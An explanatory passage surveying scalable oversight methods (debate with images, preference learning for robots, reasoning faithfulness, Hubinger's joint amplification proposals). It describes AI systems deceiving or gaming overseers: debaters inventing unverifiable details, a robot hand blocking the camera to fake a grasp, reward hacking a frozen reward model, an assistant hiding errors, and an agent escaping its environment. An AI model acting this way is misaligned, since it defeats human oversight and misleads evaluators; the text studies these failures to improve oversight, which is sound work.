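Self-play training could encourage debaters to invent details when the judge cannot see the image. Adhikari and Lapata's judge gives more credit to detailed observations, so a debater trained to win might add convincing details whether or not they were in the picture. The opponent could deny them, but the judge could not check which debater was right. Self-play in text creates the same incentive wherever the judge cannot verify a claim, though a quotation tool reduces it.

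### Crops, pointing and marked regions

A crop, a piece cut from the original picture, is the closest visual equivalent of a verified quotation. If a program makes the crop from coordinates the debater supplies, the debater cannot alter what it shows. But the judge must be able to see it. Molmo models can point to objects in an image by giving their coordinates, but a text-only judge that receives the coordinates can't look at the spot.

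A text-only judge can settle a dispute about an image if the dispute depends on something a program can measure. In the hospital map debate, a simple program could have reported the average colour of each state as numbers for the judge to compare. This method would not help a judge decide whether a face looks frightened.

In *Debate with Images*, Fang, Hou and colleagues let debaters support their arguments with visual evidence. A debater can zoom in on part of an image, draw on it, separate an object from its background or estimate how far away things are. The debater specifies the operation, and the system applies it to the original image and shows the result to the other debaters and the judge, who also sees the whole image.

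Some debaters argue that another model's response to a user was deceptive, and others argue that it wasn't. In one test case, a user asks for text to promote a beach, and the model praises the scenery while ignoring pollution visible in the photograph. Fang and colleagues count a response as deceptive if it misrepresents how the model itself interpreted the image, so the debaters and the judge can also read the model's reasoning.

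The table compares the verdicts with labels from human experts. In the words-only version, the debaters could see the image but could not submit visual evidence.

| Model | Judge alone | Majority vote of three models | Debate in words only | Debate with visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 80.0% |
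| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% | 69.2% | 72.0% | 77.3% |

Debate with visual evidence did better than debate in words alone for all four models, by between 2.3 and 5.5 points. Most of GPT-4o's overall improvement came from the arguments. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate in words made the verdicts slightly worse, and only debate with visual evidence beat the judge alone.

These percentages look more impressive than they are, because most of the responses were deceptive. The error rates that Fang and colleagues report imply that about 71% were, so a judge that always answered "deceptive" would be right that often. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose from 0.30 to 0.46 for GPT-4o, and from 0.48 to 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

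Visual evidence helped less on other tasks. On HallusionBench, whose questions can't be answered without the image, visual evidence added 0.5 to 2.2 points to debate in words. On safety judgements where the images mattered less, it helped two models and hurt the other two.

Zooming in was the most useful single operation. With two debaters and two rounds, Qwen scored 73.3% when it could only zoom, 71.2% when it could only draw on the image, and 68.4% when it had every tool. GPT-4o scored about 77% whether it could only zoom or had every tool.

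The operations also differ in how much a judge can trust them. A crop contains only what was in the original picture. A drawn box shows where a debater wants the judge to look, but a label such as "less than two metres" is still a claim. Distance estimates and object outlines come from other models, which can make mistakes.

Even an accurate crop can mislead, much as true pixels did in the digit experiment. For example, a close-up of clean sand can make a polluted beach look clean. The opponent can answer with a crop of the rubbish. Answering is harder when no single crop shows the pattern, as with the hazy lungs.

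Fang and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that a deceptive debater needs more visual evidence than an honest one because it has to steer attention away from whatever contradicts its story. They prove that visual evidence can preserve more information about the image over several rounds than text can, assuming a fixed fraction of the information survives each round. More information does not guarantee a more accurate verdict, since a debater still chooses which parts of the image to show.

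Their judge was a large model and could see the image, so the experiment does not test whether crops would help a judge with little or no access to the picture. A direct test would repeat Adhikari and Lapata's debates and compare a judge that sees only the crops the debaters choose with one that reads only their words.

### Debate meant only to raise accuracy

Many papers use "debate" for a different method, usually called *multi-agent debate*. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own to reach a better final answer. The models need not take opposite sides, and one model's gain is not another's loss. The method also has no supervisor who is less capable than the models.

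*DREAM* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, October 2026) applies this method to images and addresses two problems. The agents usually all see the image at the same resolution, although a dense chart may need a higher one than a simple photograph. The agents also tend to give in to each other, so one with the right answer may drop it when the others confidently describe something that isn't there.

Before the discussion begins, each agent answers the question at a different resolution. The system measures how uncertain each agent is with

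uncertainty = −(1/n) × Σ log p

where n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, and p is the probability the model gave to each token. A low value means that the model found its own response likely. The system uses these scores to choose the resolutions for the discussion.

The system measures each agent's uncertainty in every round. If an agent is much less certain at the end than it was earlier, the system treats this as a sign that the agent gave in to the group, and passes on the agent's most confident earlier answer. A judge then combines the agents' answers.

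Across six benchmarks, DREAM raised average accuracy over ordinary multi-agent debate by 1.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.2%. DREAM also used more computation, because the agents processed images at several resolutions.

These gains do not show that anyone could supervise the agents. A group of models can become more accurate because it looks at an image several times, or because errors cancel out in a vote. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found multi-agent debate did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. An oversight experiment has to measure whether the judge reaches the right answer more often than it would alone, and whether it can tell when a more capable model is wrong. DREAM's confidence scores would not help the judge much in detecting such errors, since a model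 can assign high confidence to a false description.

The difference in purpose also makes comparisons between the methods hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues used the method from *Debate with Images* to answer benchmark questions, and it did worse than a single model answering directly, averaging 41.4% against 45.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They blame its fixed resolution, which makes it hard to balance small details against the whole picture. But Fang and colleagues designed the method to judge whether another model's response was deceptive, and their main tests used much larger models.

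## Overseeing motor outputs

In the image debates, the picture stayed the same while the agents argued about it. A robot, however, outputs a stream of motor commands, and each command changes the situation in which the next one takes effect.

Suppose a robot arm has seven joints and receives a new target for each joint 50 times a second. Ten seconds of movement take 3,500 numbers. A person reading one of them, such as a target of 0.42 radians for the elbow, cannot tell whether it is good, because its effect depends on where the arm is, how fast it is moving and what it is holding. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) makes a similar point about simulated bodies with many joints and a non-human shape. People struggle to control such a body and to judge whether a single action in a given situation was good.

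Any method that learns by imitation has a problem when people find the machine hard to control. Hubinger had this kind of method in mind when he doubted that amplification would suit fine motor control. A person can steer a two-fingered arm through a task by remote control, but it is much less clear how they would show a six-legged machine how to run.

Motor outputs also differ in timing. The effects of a command appear only after the robot has acted, and some are permanent. If a judge needs four seconds to approve a command, the arm in this example should have received 200 more by then. The delay matters most when someone has to approve actions while the robot is working. During training, a judge can watch recordings, and developers can pause a simulator for as long as they like.

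A judge could look at four different things, and each leaves something out:

| What the judge sees | Example | What the judge can assess | What the judge can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command | "Elbow to 0.42 radians" | Very little | Almost everything about its effect |
| A recorded trajectory | A two-second video of the arm lifting a glass | Whether the movement looked right | Anything the camera did not record |
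| A plan | "Pick up the glass, then put it on the shelf" | Whether the steps make sense | How the robot will carry them out |
| A proposed action | "Lift the glass now with the current grip" | Whether the action seems wise | Effects that nobody predicted |

### Comparing short clips

The year before the first papers on amplification and debate, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots by showing people recorded trajectories. Three processes ran at the same time:

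1. The network that controlled the robot, called the policy, practised its task and learned to maximise a predicted reward.
2. The system picked pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A person said which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices. Its predictions supplied the reward in step 1.

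The reward model gives a number to each step of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, this comes to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless answer would not distort the model too much.

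The person only has to recognise a better movement. Reinforcement learning then works out which of the many joint commands made it better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research plan, describes this as a main advantage of reward models, because a person who supplies demonstrations has to work that out themselves.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, robots trained on 700 human comparisons between clips performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds. Depending on the task, human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as comparisons computed from the true reward. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where human comparisons were more useful, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

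The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, although the researchers gave the feedback themselves. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot had about 70 hours of simulated practice in the background. A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a much less elegant backflip.

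This training did not need a language model. People read a short description of each task, but the agents learned only from people's comparisons of movement. Clips worked much better than still frames, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. A single frame of a robot in mid-air does not show whether it is about to land on its foot.

People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the reward model learned only from early clips, it captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies never ended.

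A person watching a clip of a robot cannot see torque, the twisting force at its joints, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques that the standard versions of these robotics tasks include. Training a robot only on judgments of clips therefore does little to discourage it from straining its motors or pressing too hard, unless pressing too hard has a visible effect.

### The hand in front of the camera

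In the same project, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so to the evaluator it seemed to be holding the object. DeepMind (2020) later used this case to show that human feedback can itself introduce errors into the reward.

OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth, but someone first had to notice that the grasp was fake.

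The underlying problem is *partial observability*, meaning that the judge sees only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse it mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and mention the robot hand as an earlier example. In their model, every possible course of events has a true return, G, the total reward it deserves. The judge sees only an observation, such as a video, and estimates the return from what they believe happened. Training on the judge's choices then maximises this estimated return, G_obs, instead of G.

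Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. One robot tries to grasp the object and succeeds 60% of the time, and its failures are obvious on video. Another robot hovers in front of the camera and never grasps anything, but its video always looks like a success. If the person scores every apparent success as 1, the first robot gets an average estimated return of 0.6 and the second gets 1, so training favours hovering.

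Making the person more suspicious would not help in this example. If they believed only one in ten of the successful-looking videos, hovering would score 0.1 and honest attempts 0.06, because both produce the same video and hovering does so more reliably. A second camera would help by making the two behaviours look different.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which training can go wrong. Both compare the trained policy with the one that is truly best:

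- *Deceptive inflation* means that the person overestimates the policy's return by more on average, and that its estimated return is higher as a result. Hovering is an example.
- *Overjustification* means that the person underestimates the policy's return by less on average, but that its true return is lower. A packing robot might hold every item up to the camera to prove that it has the right one, and pack fewer items.

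They prove that at least one of these must happen if training reaches a policy that looks best to the person but is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The reason is visible in the following identity, where each term is an average:

estimated return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

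The trained policy has a higher estimated return than the best policy but a lower true return. The identity therefore implies that the trained policy has more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

Lang and colleagues show that developers can sometimes correct for this by working out what the person could see, but that some feedback is ambiguous even when developers know exactly what the person believes. Suppose a person values a real grasp at 1 and a hover at 0, and thinks that half of the successful-looking videos show a real grasp. They will value each video at ½. Someone with the same belief who valued a hover at 1 and a real grasp at 0 would also value each video at ½. The two people would make the same choices, so developers could not learn from any amount of feedback which goal to give the robot.

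Without such ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. In four tests on simple problems, ordinary training never led to the best policy. Accounting for the person's limited view did so three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

The tests involved an AI assistant that installed software and could hide error messages from its user, so partial observability also arises without movement. But a robot can change what its judge sees just by moving, and its developers may not think of every way it could do so.

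### Adding helpers

Recursive reward modelling is the version of amplification best suited to this problem, because people give feedback on behaviour and do not have to demonstrate it. Developers first train an agent, A₁, on ordinary human feedback. A₁ then helps people evaluate a second agent, A₂, which can help them evaluate a third, and so on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Other agents summarise the plot and check the spelling so that the person evaluating it does not have to read the whole book.

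For a robot that lifts a glass, one helper could look through the other cameras and flag any moment when the hand blocked the view. Another could read the force sensors and report whether the fingers touched the glass before it rose. A third could compare the torques with the motors' limits. With these reports, a person could catch a fake grasp and penalise a movement that looked fine but strained the joints.

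The helpers' tasks have to be simpler and narrower than the robot's, which seems plausible here because finding the moment of contact in a sensor log should be easier than picking up a glass. The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks how much noise the robot makes, training may make it louder or quieter. Under the plan, one agent could propose a list of checks and another could look for omissions. The plan leaves open whether a helper's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the agents it helps to train.

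These helpers would not all have to be language models. A contact detector, for example, could turn on a light. But a person who does not know robotics would probably need words to understand why a particular torque was dangerous, or to discuss which checks were missing.

The 2018 plan illustrates the method with a novel and a research paper, not with movement. Robotics researchers have tested one component, a trained model that scores recordings of a robot. They used a single evaluator, so they did not test the recursive part of the proposal, in which each agent helps people judge the next.

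### A debate about one grip

Debate can also apply to robots, but Irving and colleagues note that it would take one debate per action, because the robot cannot compute an action until it has taken the previous one. An arm that receives 50 sets of commands a second would need 3,000 debates for every minute of movement. Developers could have a trained model judge most of these debates, or hold debates only about larger actions, such as lifting a glass.

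Suppose a robot has two rubber fingers around a glass, and the debaters disagree about what it should do next:

1. Alice proposes lifting the glass now, with each finger pressing at 4 newtons.
2. Bob says the glass will slip, and proposes tightening the grip to 8 newtons first.
3. Alice replies that the glass weighs 3 newtons. The coefficient of friction between rubber and dry glass is about 0.5, she says, so the two fingers can hold 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 newtons.
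4. Bob says the glass is wet, which lowers the coefficient to 0.3, so the fingers can hold only 2.4 newtons. He shows a close-up of water drops next to the left finger.
5. Alice shows a view from a second camera, in which the drops are on the inside of the glass. She adds that 8 newtons could crack it.

The judge can check a lot of this because the arithmetic is simple, a sensor can measure the force of each finger, and the two camera views can show where the drops are. The debate has also narrowed a question about motor control to whether a small patch of glass is wet.

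But the judge cannot see that patch, because the finger is covering it. The judge also cannot observe whether 8 newtons would crack the glass unless the robot applies that force. A physical robot can carry out only one of the two proposals, so nobody will find out what the other would have done. A simulator could run both, but the result would depend on the coefficient of friction that developers set, which is what Alice and Bob disagree about.

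The robot might settle the matter by raising the glass one millimetre while a sensor checks whether the fingers slide. As with revealing a pixel, neither debater could dispute the result. This test would not work for actions that are harmful even on a small scale, or that have no small version, such as letting go of the glass.

A robot's earlier movements affect what evidence exists, whereas debaters who argue about a photograph cannot change what is in it. If the robot's hand blocked the only camera, neither Alice nor Bob can show the judge the missing view. The rule that debaters must not be able to fake evidence therefore has to cover the cameras and sensors as well as the debate. Developers could use fixed cameras and sensor logs that the agents cannot edit.

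Debating one action at a time may also miss a fault that builds up slowly. A robot arm that moves one millimetre closer to the edge of a table with each action will eventually knock something off, even though a judge might reasonably approve every step.

### Models as judges of robot video

People cannot watch every recording that a robot produces in training, so researchers have tried using vision-language models instead. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 recordings of 14 types of real robot. Each model watched a whole attempt, read the robot's instruction, and scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5. No model did well on every kind of task.

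The researchers then trained two models of their own, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. These ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger models from major companies, although their advantage is on short tasks.

Training these judges was difficult because most collections of robot recordings contain few failures. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful recordings by pairing a video with the wrong instruction, so that a robot putting a spoon in a drawer would fail at "put the spoon in the cup", or by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. These examples can teach a judge to notice an unfinished task or the wrong task, but they do not teach it to notice a hand that is hiding an object from the camera.

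A reward model's accuracy on recordings seems to matter for training. In three simulated tasks, robots did better when their reward model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83. On real robots, training with the 8-billion-parameter model worked better than training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model, but not as well as training with rewards from people.

In the simulated tasks, robots learned much faster from a model that scored progress than from one that only predicted success or failure. *RoboJev* (October 2026), an open vision-language judge, learned from one success-or-failure label per recording. Its developers did not test whether a robot could learn from its verdicts.

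A judge that is accurate on existing recordings may still fail when a robot trains against it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent to maximise its predictions. The predicted score kept rising while the real score collapsed. A robot can move into positions that produce a misleading picture, although it cannot edit its video pixel by pixel, as someone attacking an image classifier might.

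Describing the task in language adds another weakness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same movement when someone rephrases the instruction. This problem did not arise when a person compared two backflips in 2017, because they judged both clips against the same request.

### Does the written reasoning match the movement?

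Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they act. An overseer could understand "the glass is near the edge, so I will approach from the left" much more easily than a list of joint angles. This helps only if the reasoning corresponds to the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a mismatch between a model's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

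Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two properties of reasoning in models that drive cars. Reasoning is *functional* if it improves the driving and *faithful* if it reflects how the model chose its action, and it can be functional without being faithful.

Researchers compared two versions of a driving model called Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning matched the scene in 200 driving situations. The researchers also measured how close each version's path came to an expert driver's. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning had not changed or had become worse. In some cases, the path improved although neither version's reasoning matched the scene.

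An overseer who approved of the reasoning would therefore have learned little about the driving in those cases. The sample is small, and a car's path is much simpler than a hand's movements, so the problem could be larger or smaller for robot arms.

A direct test of faithfulness is to change the model's reasoning. If someone replaces "keep in lane" with "turn right", a faithful model should turn right. Foutter and colleagues consider this test impractical as a training goal, so they train a second model, Pinocchio, to look for contradictions. The driving model's output has four parts: a description of the scene, a justification, a decision such as "keep in lane", and a path. Pinocchio checks the description against the camera image, each later part against the one before it, and the path against the justification.

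Using these checks as a reward made the reasoning 4% more faithful than the best existing method for aligning reasoning with actions, and 18% more faithful than training on the path alone. Driving quality stayed about the same. The researchers also edited images to create rare situations, for example by adding or removing an obstacle. The new model responded to these changes 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model.

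The checks can expose some unfaithful reasoning, but passing them does not prove that the model used the reasoning it wrote down. A model could choose a path in some other way and then write a consistent explanation for it.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) comes closer to measuring how much a robot model's reasoning influences its actions. The researchers interrupted the model after each step of its reasoning and made it choose an action immediately. If this action was very different from the one it chose after all the steps, the remaining steps must have influenced its choice, though this doesn't show that the reasoning was correct.

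Writing out reasoning is slow, so they also tested a version of the system that let the robot keep moving while the model was still writing. The robot's actions in that version generally depended less on the reasoning, probably because the situation had changed by the time the reasoning was ready. An overseer who wants readable reasoning from a robot may have to accept either slower movement or actions that depend less on that reasoning.

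### Overseeing only the planner

Developers could avoid many of these problems by dividing the robot's work between two models. A planner writes instructions such as "pick up the glass", and a controller turns each instruction into movement. People could then use amplification or debate on the planner, whose output is in language, and train the controller in whatever way produces the best movements.

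One example of this structure is *Hi Robot*, a hierarchical system for following open-ended instructions, which *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) cites.

There is a good argument that supervising the planner would be enough. A planner might issue an instruction every few seconds, so its overseers would have far fewer decisions to judge. The most worrying decisions, such as whether to enter a room or ignore a request to stop, would appear in the plan. A controller that could only move an arm might still be clumsy, but it could not deceive anyone or pursue a goal of its own.

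The main objection is that a safe plan can still lead to a harmful movement. "Hand the glass to the child" is a reasonable instruction but does not specify how fast the arm should move, how tightly it should grip or how close it should pass to the child's face. The planner could not specify all of this in advance, because the right force and path depend on what the controller senses along the way. The survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that these models respond poorly in fast-changing situations that involve physical contact, and that their errors build up over long tasks.

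Engineers can limit this kind of harm without relying on language, by capping the arm's speed and force, keeping it out of certain areas and fitting an emergency stop. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied agents that use language, argues that claims about deploying them must take account of hardware safeguards and real-world consequences, not just success on language benchmarks. For a slow arm that sorts parcels, such limits and a well-supervised planner may well be enough. They are less adequate for a surgical robot, because the forces it needs to do its work can also injure the patient.

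The argument also depends on the controller being narrow. In *Hi Robot*, both levels use models built from large vision-language models. Such a controller may have learned much more about the world than it needs to move an arm, which weakens the reassurance that it could not deceive anyone. If developers train it on human judgements of video, it could learn to hover in front of the camera even if the planner never writes a dishonest instruction.

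The planner also needs accurate feedback on whether the controller has carried out each instruction. If the controller drops the glass behind the counter and the planner proceeds as if it were on the shelf, the next instruction will be wrong, however carefully people have supervised the planner's reasoning. A person or a model therefore still has to judge the movement.

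## Joint training with a second objective

If people supervise only a robot's planner, the controller learns its movements without amplification or debate. Developers could instead train a single model jointly on an oversight objective, such as imitating Amp(M), and an *auxiliary objective*, such as earning reward in an environment. The auxiliary objective could teach skills that imitation teaches slowly or not at all. Hubinger's overview includes two proposals of this kind.

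### Why train on both at once?

*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a 2019 forum post, explains why developers might want joint training. ("Prosaic" alignment means aligning AI built with current methods.) The post assumes that the most capable systems will need the best available training objectives and data. Developers who train a system from scratch to win debates give these up, so their system may be weaker. They could instead train a capable system in whatever way works best and then retrain it to debate. But by then the system may have unintended goals and may hide them during retraining.

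Christiano described a third option in a comment on the post, which Hubinger quotes in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020). Developers would train an agent and a question-answerer together, so that at every stage the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". Christiano thought that a question-answerer added later could not draw on the patterns the agent had learned from its main task, so its answers would be too uninformed to provide a good reward.

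In a comment on the post, one reader thought amplification and debate depend on a bet that language modelling alone is enough. On this view, which resembles Hubinger's, language contains enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking developers want. Another commenter doubted that the two methods depend on this bet, arguing that if developers can train a language model jointly on any other objective they need, they could do the same with a different kind of model.

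That reply makes the question partly empirical, because it depends on how well joint training works. A commenter asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had also learned to answer questions. The reply separated two issues:

- Is there a network that plays the game and answers questions, but is only slightly larger than one that just plays?
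- Can joint training find that network in only slightly more time?

The commenter thought the answer to both questions was probably yes, since the question-answerer only has to report what the player has already learned. A newsletter summary posted under *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* also said the overhead could be small, but that it might be huge.

### One model, three losses

In Hubinger's proposal for amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement-learning objective, developers train M to do three things:

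1. Imitate Amp(M), as in ordinary imitative amplification.
2. Give answers that help Amp(M) earn reward in some environment.
3. Lower the probability of catastrophic behaviour, as estimated by Amp(M), which searches for inputs that would make M behave badly.

Hubinger describes this objective in words. As a single loss for training to minimise, it could be written as

loss = D(M, Amp(M)) − w × R(Amp(M)) + c × C(M)

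where D is the distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s, R is the reward Amp(M) earns, and C is the estimated probability of catastrophe. The weights w and c set how much the reward and the catastrophe estimate count relative to imitation.

The human, not M, acts in the environment. M's answers help the human, and training rewards M for the result. Suppose a person is directing a robot arm to put a glass on a shelf and asks M whether the grip is firm enough. If M's answer helps the person get the glass onto the shelf, training makes that kind of answer more likely. The reward therefore adds information from outside the conversation. With imitation alone, M would learn to give whatever answer it and the person would reach together, even if that answer was wrong.

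Hubinger thinks reward and imitation could each make up for a weakness in the other. Reward gives M more to learn from than imitation does, and it can teach long tasks where it is hard to tell which step led to success. Imitation gives M feedback even when reward is rare. The drawback is that developers have to run the environment.

The reward could also make M harder to oversee. Hubinger would like M to be *myopic*, meaning that it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by the output's consequences. An overseer might be able to verify myopia even if it could not detect deception directly. Rewarding M for what happens later pushes it away from myopia.

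M also earns reward by changing what a person does. It might learn to explain things clearly, which would help the overseer, but it might also learn to trick the person. For example, if a hesitant person tends to run out of time, M could earn more reward by always saying that the grip is firm.

### Annealing back to imitation

Annealing means gradually changing the weight of one loss relative to another. Developers could start with a large w, so that M learns from the reward, and then reduce w to zero. In the limit, M would approximate HCH, as in ordinary imitative amplification. If they instead increased w until imitation no longer mattered, M would in the limit learn whatever behaviour does best in the environment. Hubinger expects developers would usually want to anneal towards imitation, because HCH is easier to understand.

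A small example shows what annealing does to a skill. Suppose a model can choose action A or action B. HCH would pick B with probability 0.1. B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing. Leaving out the catastrophe term, the model maximises

w × (expected reward) − KL(p‖h)

where p is the model's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action, and h is HCH's policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far p is from h. It is zero when they are the same.

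The best policy multiplies HCH's probability for each action by e raised to the power w × reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability of picking B is therefore

p(B) = 0.1eʷ / (0.1eʷ + 0.9)

| Weight on reward (w) | Probability of picking B | Divergence from HCH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.58 |

At w = 4, the model has mostly learned to pick B. When developers return w to zero, the best policy is again to pick B 10% of the time. The model keeps the skill only if HCH would show it. If HCH picked B 90% of the time, the fully annealed model would too.

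With unlimited training, annealing to imitation would therefore produce the same model as imitation alone. Real training is limited, so the reward could still help M reach that result sooner. HCH might pick B only after a long chain of questions that M cannot yet follow. Training on the reward could lead M to pick B early on, and later imitation would preserve that choice.

Hubinger argues that joint training works only if the behaviour that earns the most reward is close enough to HCH's that practising one helps with the other. Success on the second task therefore probably has to correlate strongly with good imitation of HCH. He suggests language modelling and tasks in which the model tries to win human approval, such as debate.

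Developers could also stop annealing before the model loses the skill. But that model would not have reached HCH, so Hubinger's argument for the safety of HCH would not fully apply to it.

### Imitation as a constraint

Hubinger's other option is to keep the reward permanently and use imitation as a constraint, so the model would earn as much reward as it could without diverging from HCH by more than a fixed amount. In the example, a limit of 0.41 on the divergence lets the model pick B 45% of the time, and a limit of 1.58 lets it pick B 86% of the time. At a limit of about 2.3, it can pick B every time.

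This preserves the skill, but its safety depends on how developers measure the distance and how much harm a small departure from HCH can do. Suppose HCH takes some disastrous action once in a thousand decisions. A model that takes it once in a hundred, but otherwise matches HCH, has a divergence of only about 0.014, well within a limit of 0.41. The catastrophe term is meant to catch such cases, but it relies on Amp(M) recognising them.

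The measure also determines whether the model can learn to do something HCH would never do. KL(p‖h) is infinite if the model ever takes an action that HCH gives zero probability, so the model could not learn that action from any reward. Ordinary training on examples of HCH's behaviour corresponds to the reverse measure, KL(h‖p), which grows only when the model becomes less likely to do what HCH does. With that measure and w = 2, the model would pick B half the time even if HCH never picked it.

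A constraint could make the finished system more or less useful than one trained on reward alone. Hubinger suggests that staying close to HCH might make the model better at dealing with people, but it could also prevent the model from doing the task well.

### Do motor tasks meet Hubinger's condition?

Fine motor control seems a poor fit for joint training. An arm that needs new joint targets 50 times a second must react to what it senses, and learning to do this does not obviously help a model predict what a tree of people would say. HCH could in principle calculate each movement from the laws of physics, since the tree is unlimited, but no real training run would come close to that. If developers annealed towards imitation of people who cannot produce the movement, they would probably remove the skill that the reward was supposed to add.

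Other parts of a robot's job fit better, such as deciding which glass to pick up or whether it is safe to enter a room, because people can make and explain these judgements. Practising these decisions could plausibly help M imitate HCH, and the reward might correct some of the people's mistakes. But these are decisions for a planner, and amplification could already handle them in words.

The simulated backflip is a harder case, because people could judge it but not demonstrate it. Developers could replace the imitation loss with approval, so that Amp(M) scores the movement. Annealing towards approval would not remove the backflip as long as Amp(M) kept scoring it highly. But the endpoint would no longer be HCH, which Hubinger's case for safety depends on.

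### Training a separate agent

Hubinger's proposal for amplification alongside reinforcement learning uses two models. An agent, π, acts in the environment, and M answers questions. Developers train them together:

- π learns to earn reward and to lower the probability of catastrophe, as Amp(M) estimates it.
- M learns to imitate Amp(M), and to lower the estimated probability that M itself will cause a catastrophe.
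- M also learns to tell the human whatever helps Amp(M) predict what π will do and how the environment will respond.

At the end of training, developers discard π and deploy only M. By then, M should be able to give a person enough information about π's behaviour that the person and M together can match π's performance.

M's extra reward comes from accurate predictions and not from the results of its answers, so this version gives M less incentive to manipulate people. M should also stay myopic more easily, although Hubinger notes that a myopic model might struggle to predict an agent that plans far ahead. Developers can train π with few restrictions, which could make the method more competitive, but they have to pay for two models.

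If developers anneal towards imitation, M again approaches HCH. Even if they keep the prediction loss, HCH can remain the best solution as long as it can predict both π and the environment perfectly.

π may be dangerous before developers discard it. It could choose its actions to influence how M develops, or break out of its test environment. Amp(M) therefore has to recognise a dangerous π during training, and learning to predict π's behaviour should help it do so.

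For a robot arm, discarding π means discarding the controller. M might explain how to catch a slipping glass, but a person following its advice could not send 50 commands a second. Developers might prefer to deploy π and keep M as its overseer. That would skip discarding π, a step Hubinger calls critical, and Amp(M) would have to predict every harmful movement π might make in use.

### Debate as the second objective

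The environment in Hubinger's first proposal could be a debate. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* describes this version, in which copies of Amp(M) debate each other. Training goes as follows:

1. The system picks a question.
2. One side gives an argument, including what it thinks the answer is. Amp(M) produces the argument when the extra human effort seems worthwhile, and M produces it alone otherwise.
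3. The system records the argument and how the debater arrived at it, so that others can inspect the process.
4. Amp(M) decides whether the argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the other side takes a turn.
5. When the debate ends, Amp(M) decides which side's arguments were more helpful, and the winner gains what the loser loses.
6. Developers train M on this reward, on the catastrophe penalty, and on the difference between M's answer and Amp(M)'s for the questions that came up along the way.

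In the holiday example, M might suggest Bali because it is warm. Amp(M) judges this answer insufficient, and the other side points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. If Amp(M) rates the second argument as more helpful, the reward makes M more likely to raise problems like the passport. The imitation loss also trains M to judge the arguments as Amp(M) did.

Hubinger lists three ways to combine the reward with imitation. Developers could add them with fixed weights, maximise the reward while keeping imitation above some minimum standard, or count the imitation error as part of the reward.

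Training can also move between amplification and debate, either by annealing the losses or by changing how long the debates last. If every debate stops after one argument, the method becomes imitative amplification, and longer debates bring it closer to pure debate. Hubinger likes that the length can adjust automatically, since Amp(M) will tend to stop early when its first answers are good and continue when they are not. But if Amp(M) stops at a first answer that is persuasive and wrong, no opponent gets a chance to expose the mistake.

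A commenter questioned whether the usual argument for debate still holds when the model advises a person instead of playing the game itself. Suppose M advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but this person plays rock on a third of the occasions when M recommends paper. To even out the person's actual moves, M has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. M's best advice therefore differs from the best mix of moves. Adjusting the advice in this way could conflict with the imitation loss, which trains M to answer as Amp(M) would.

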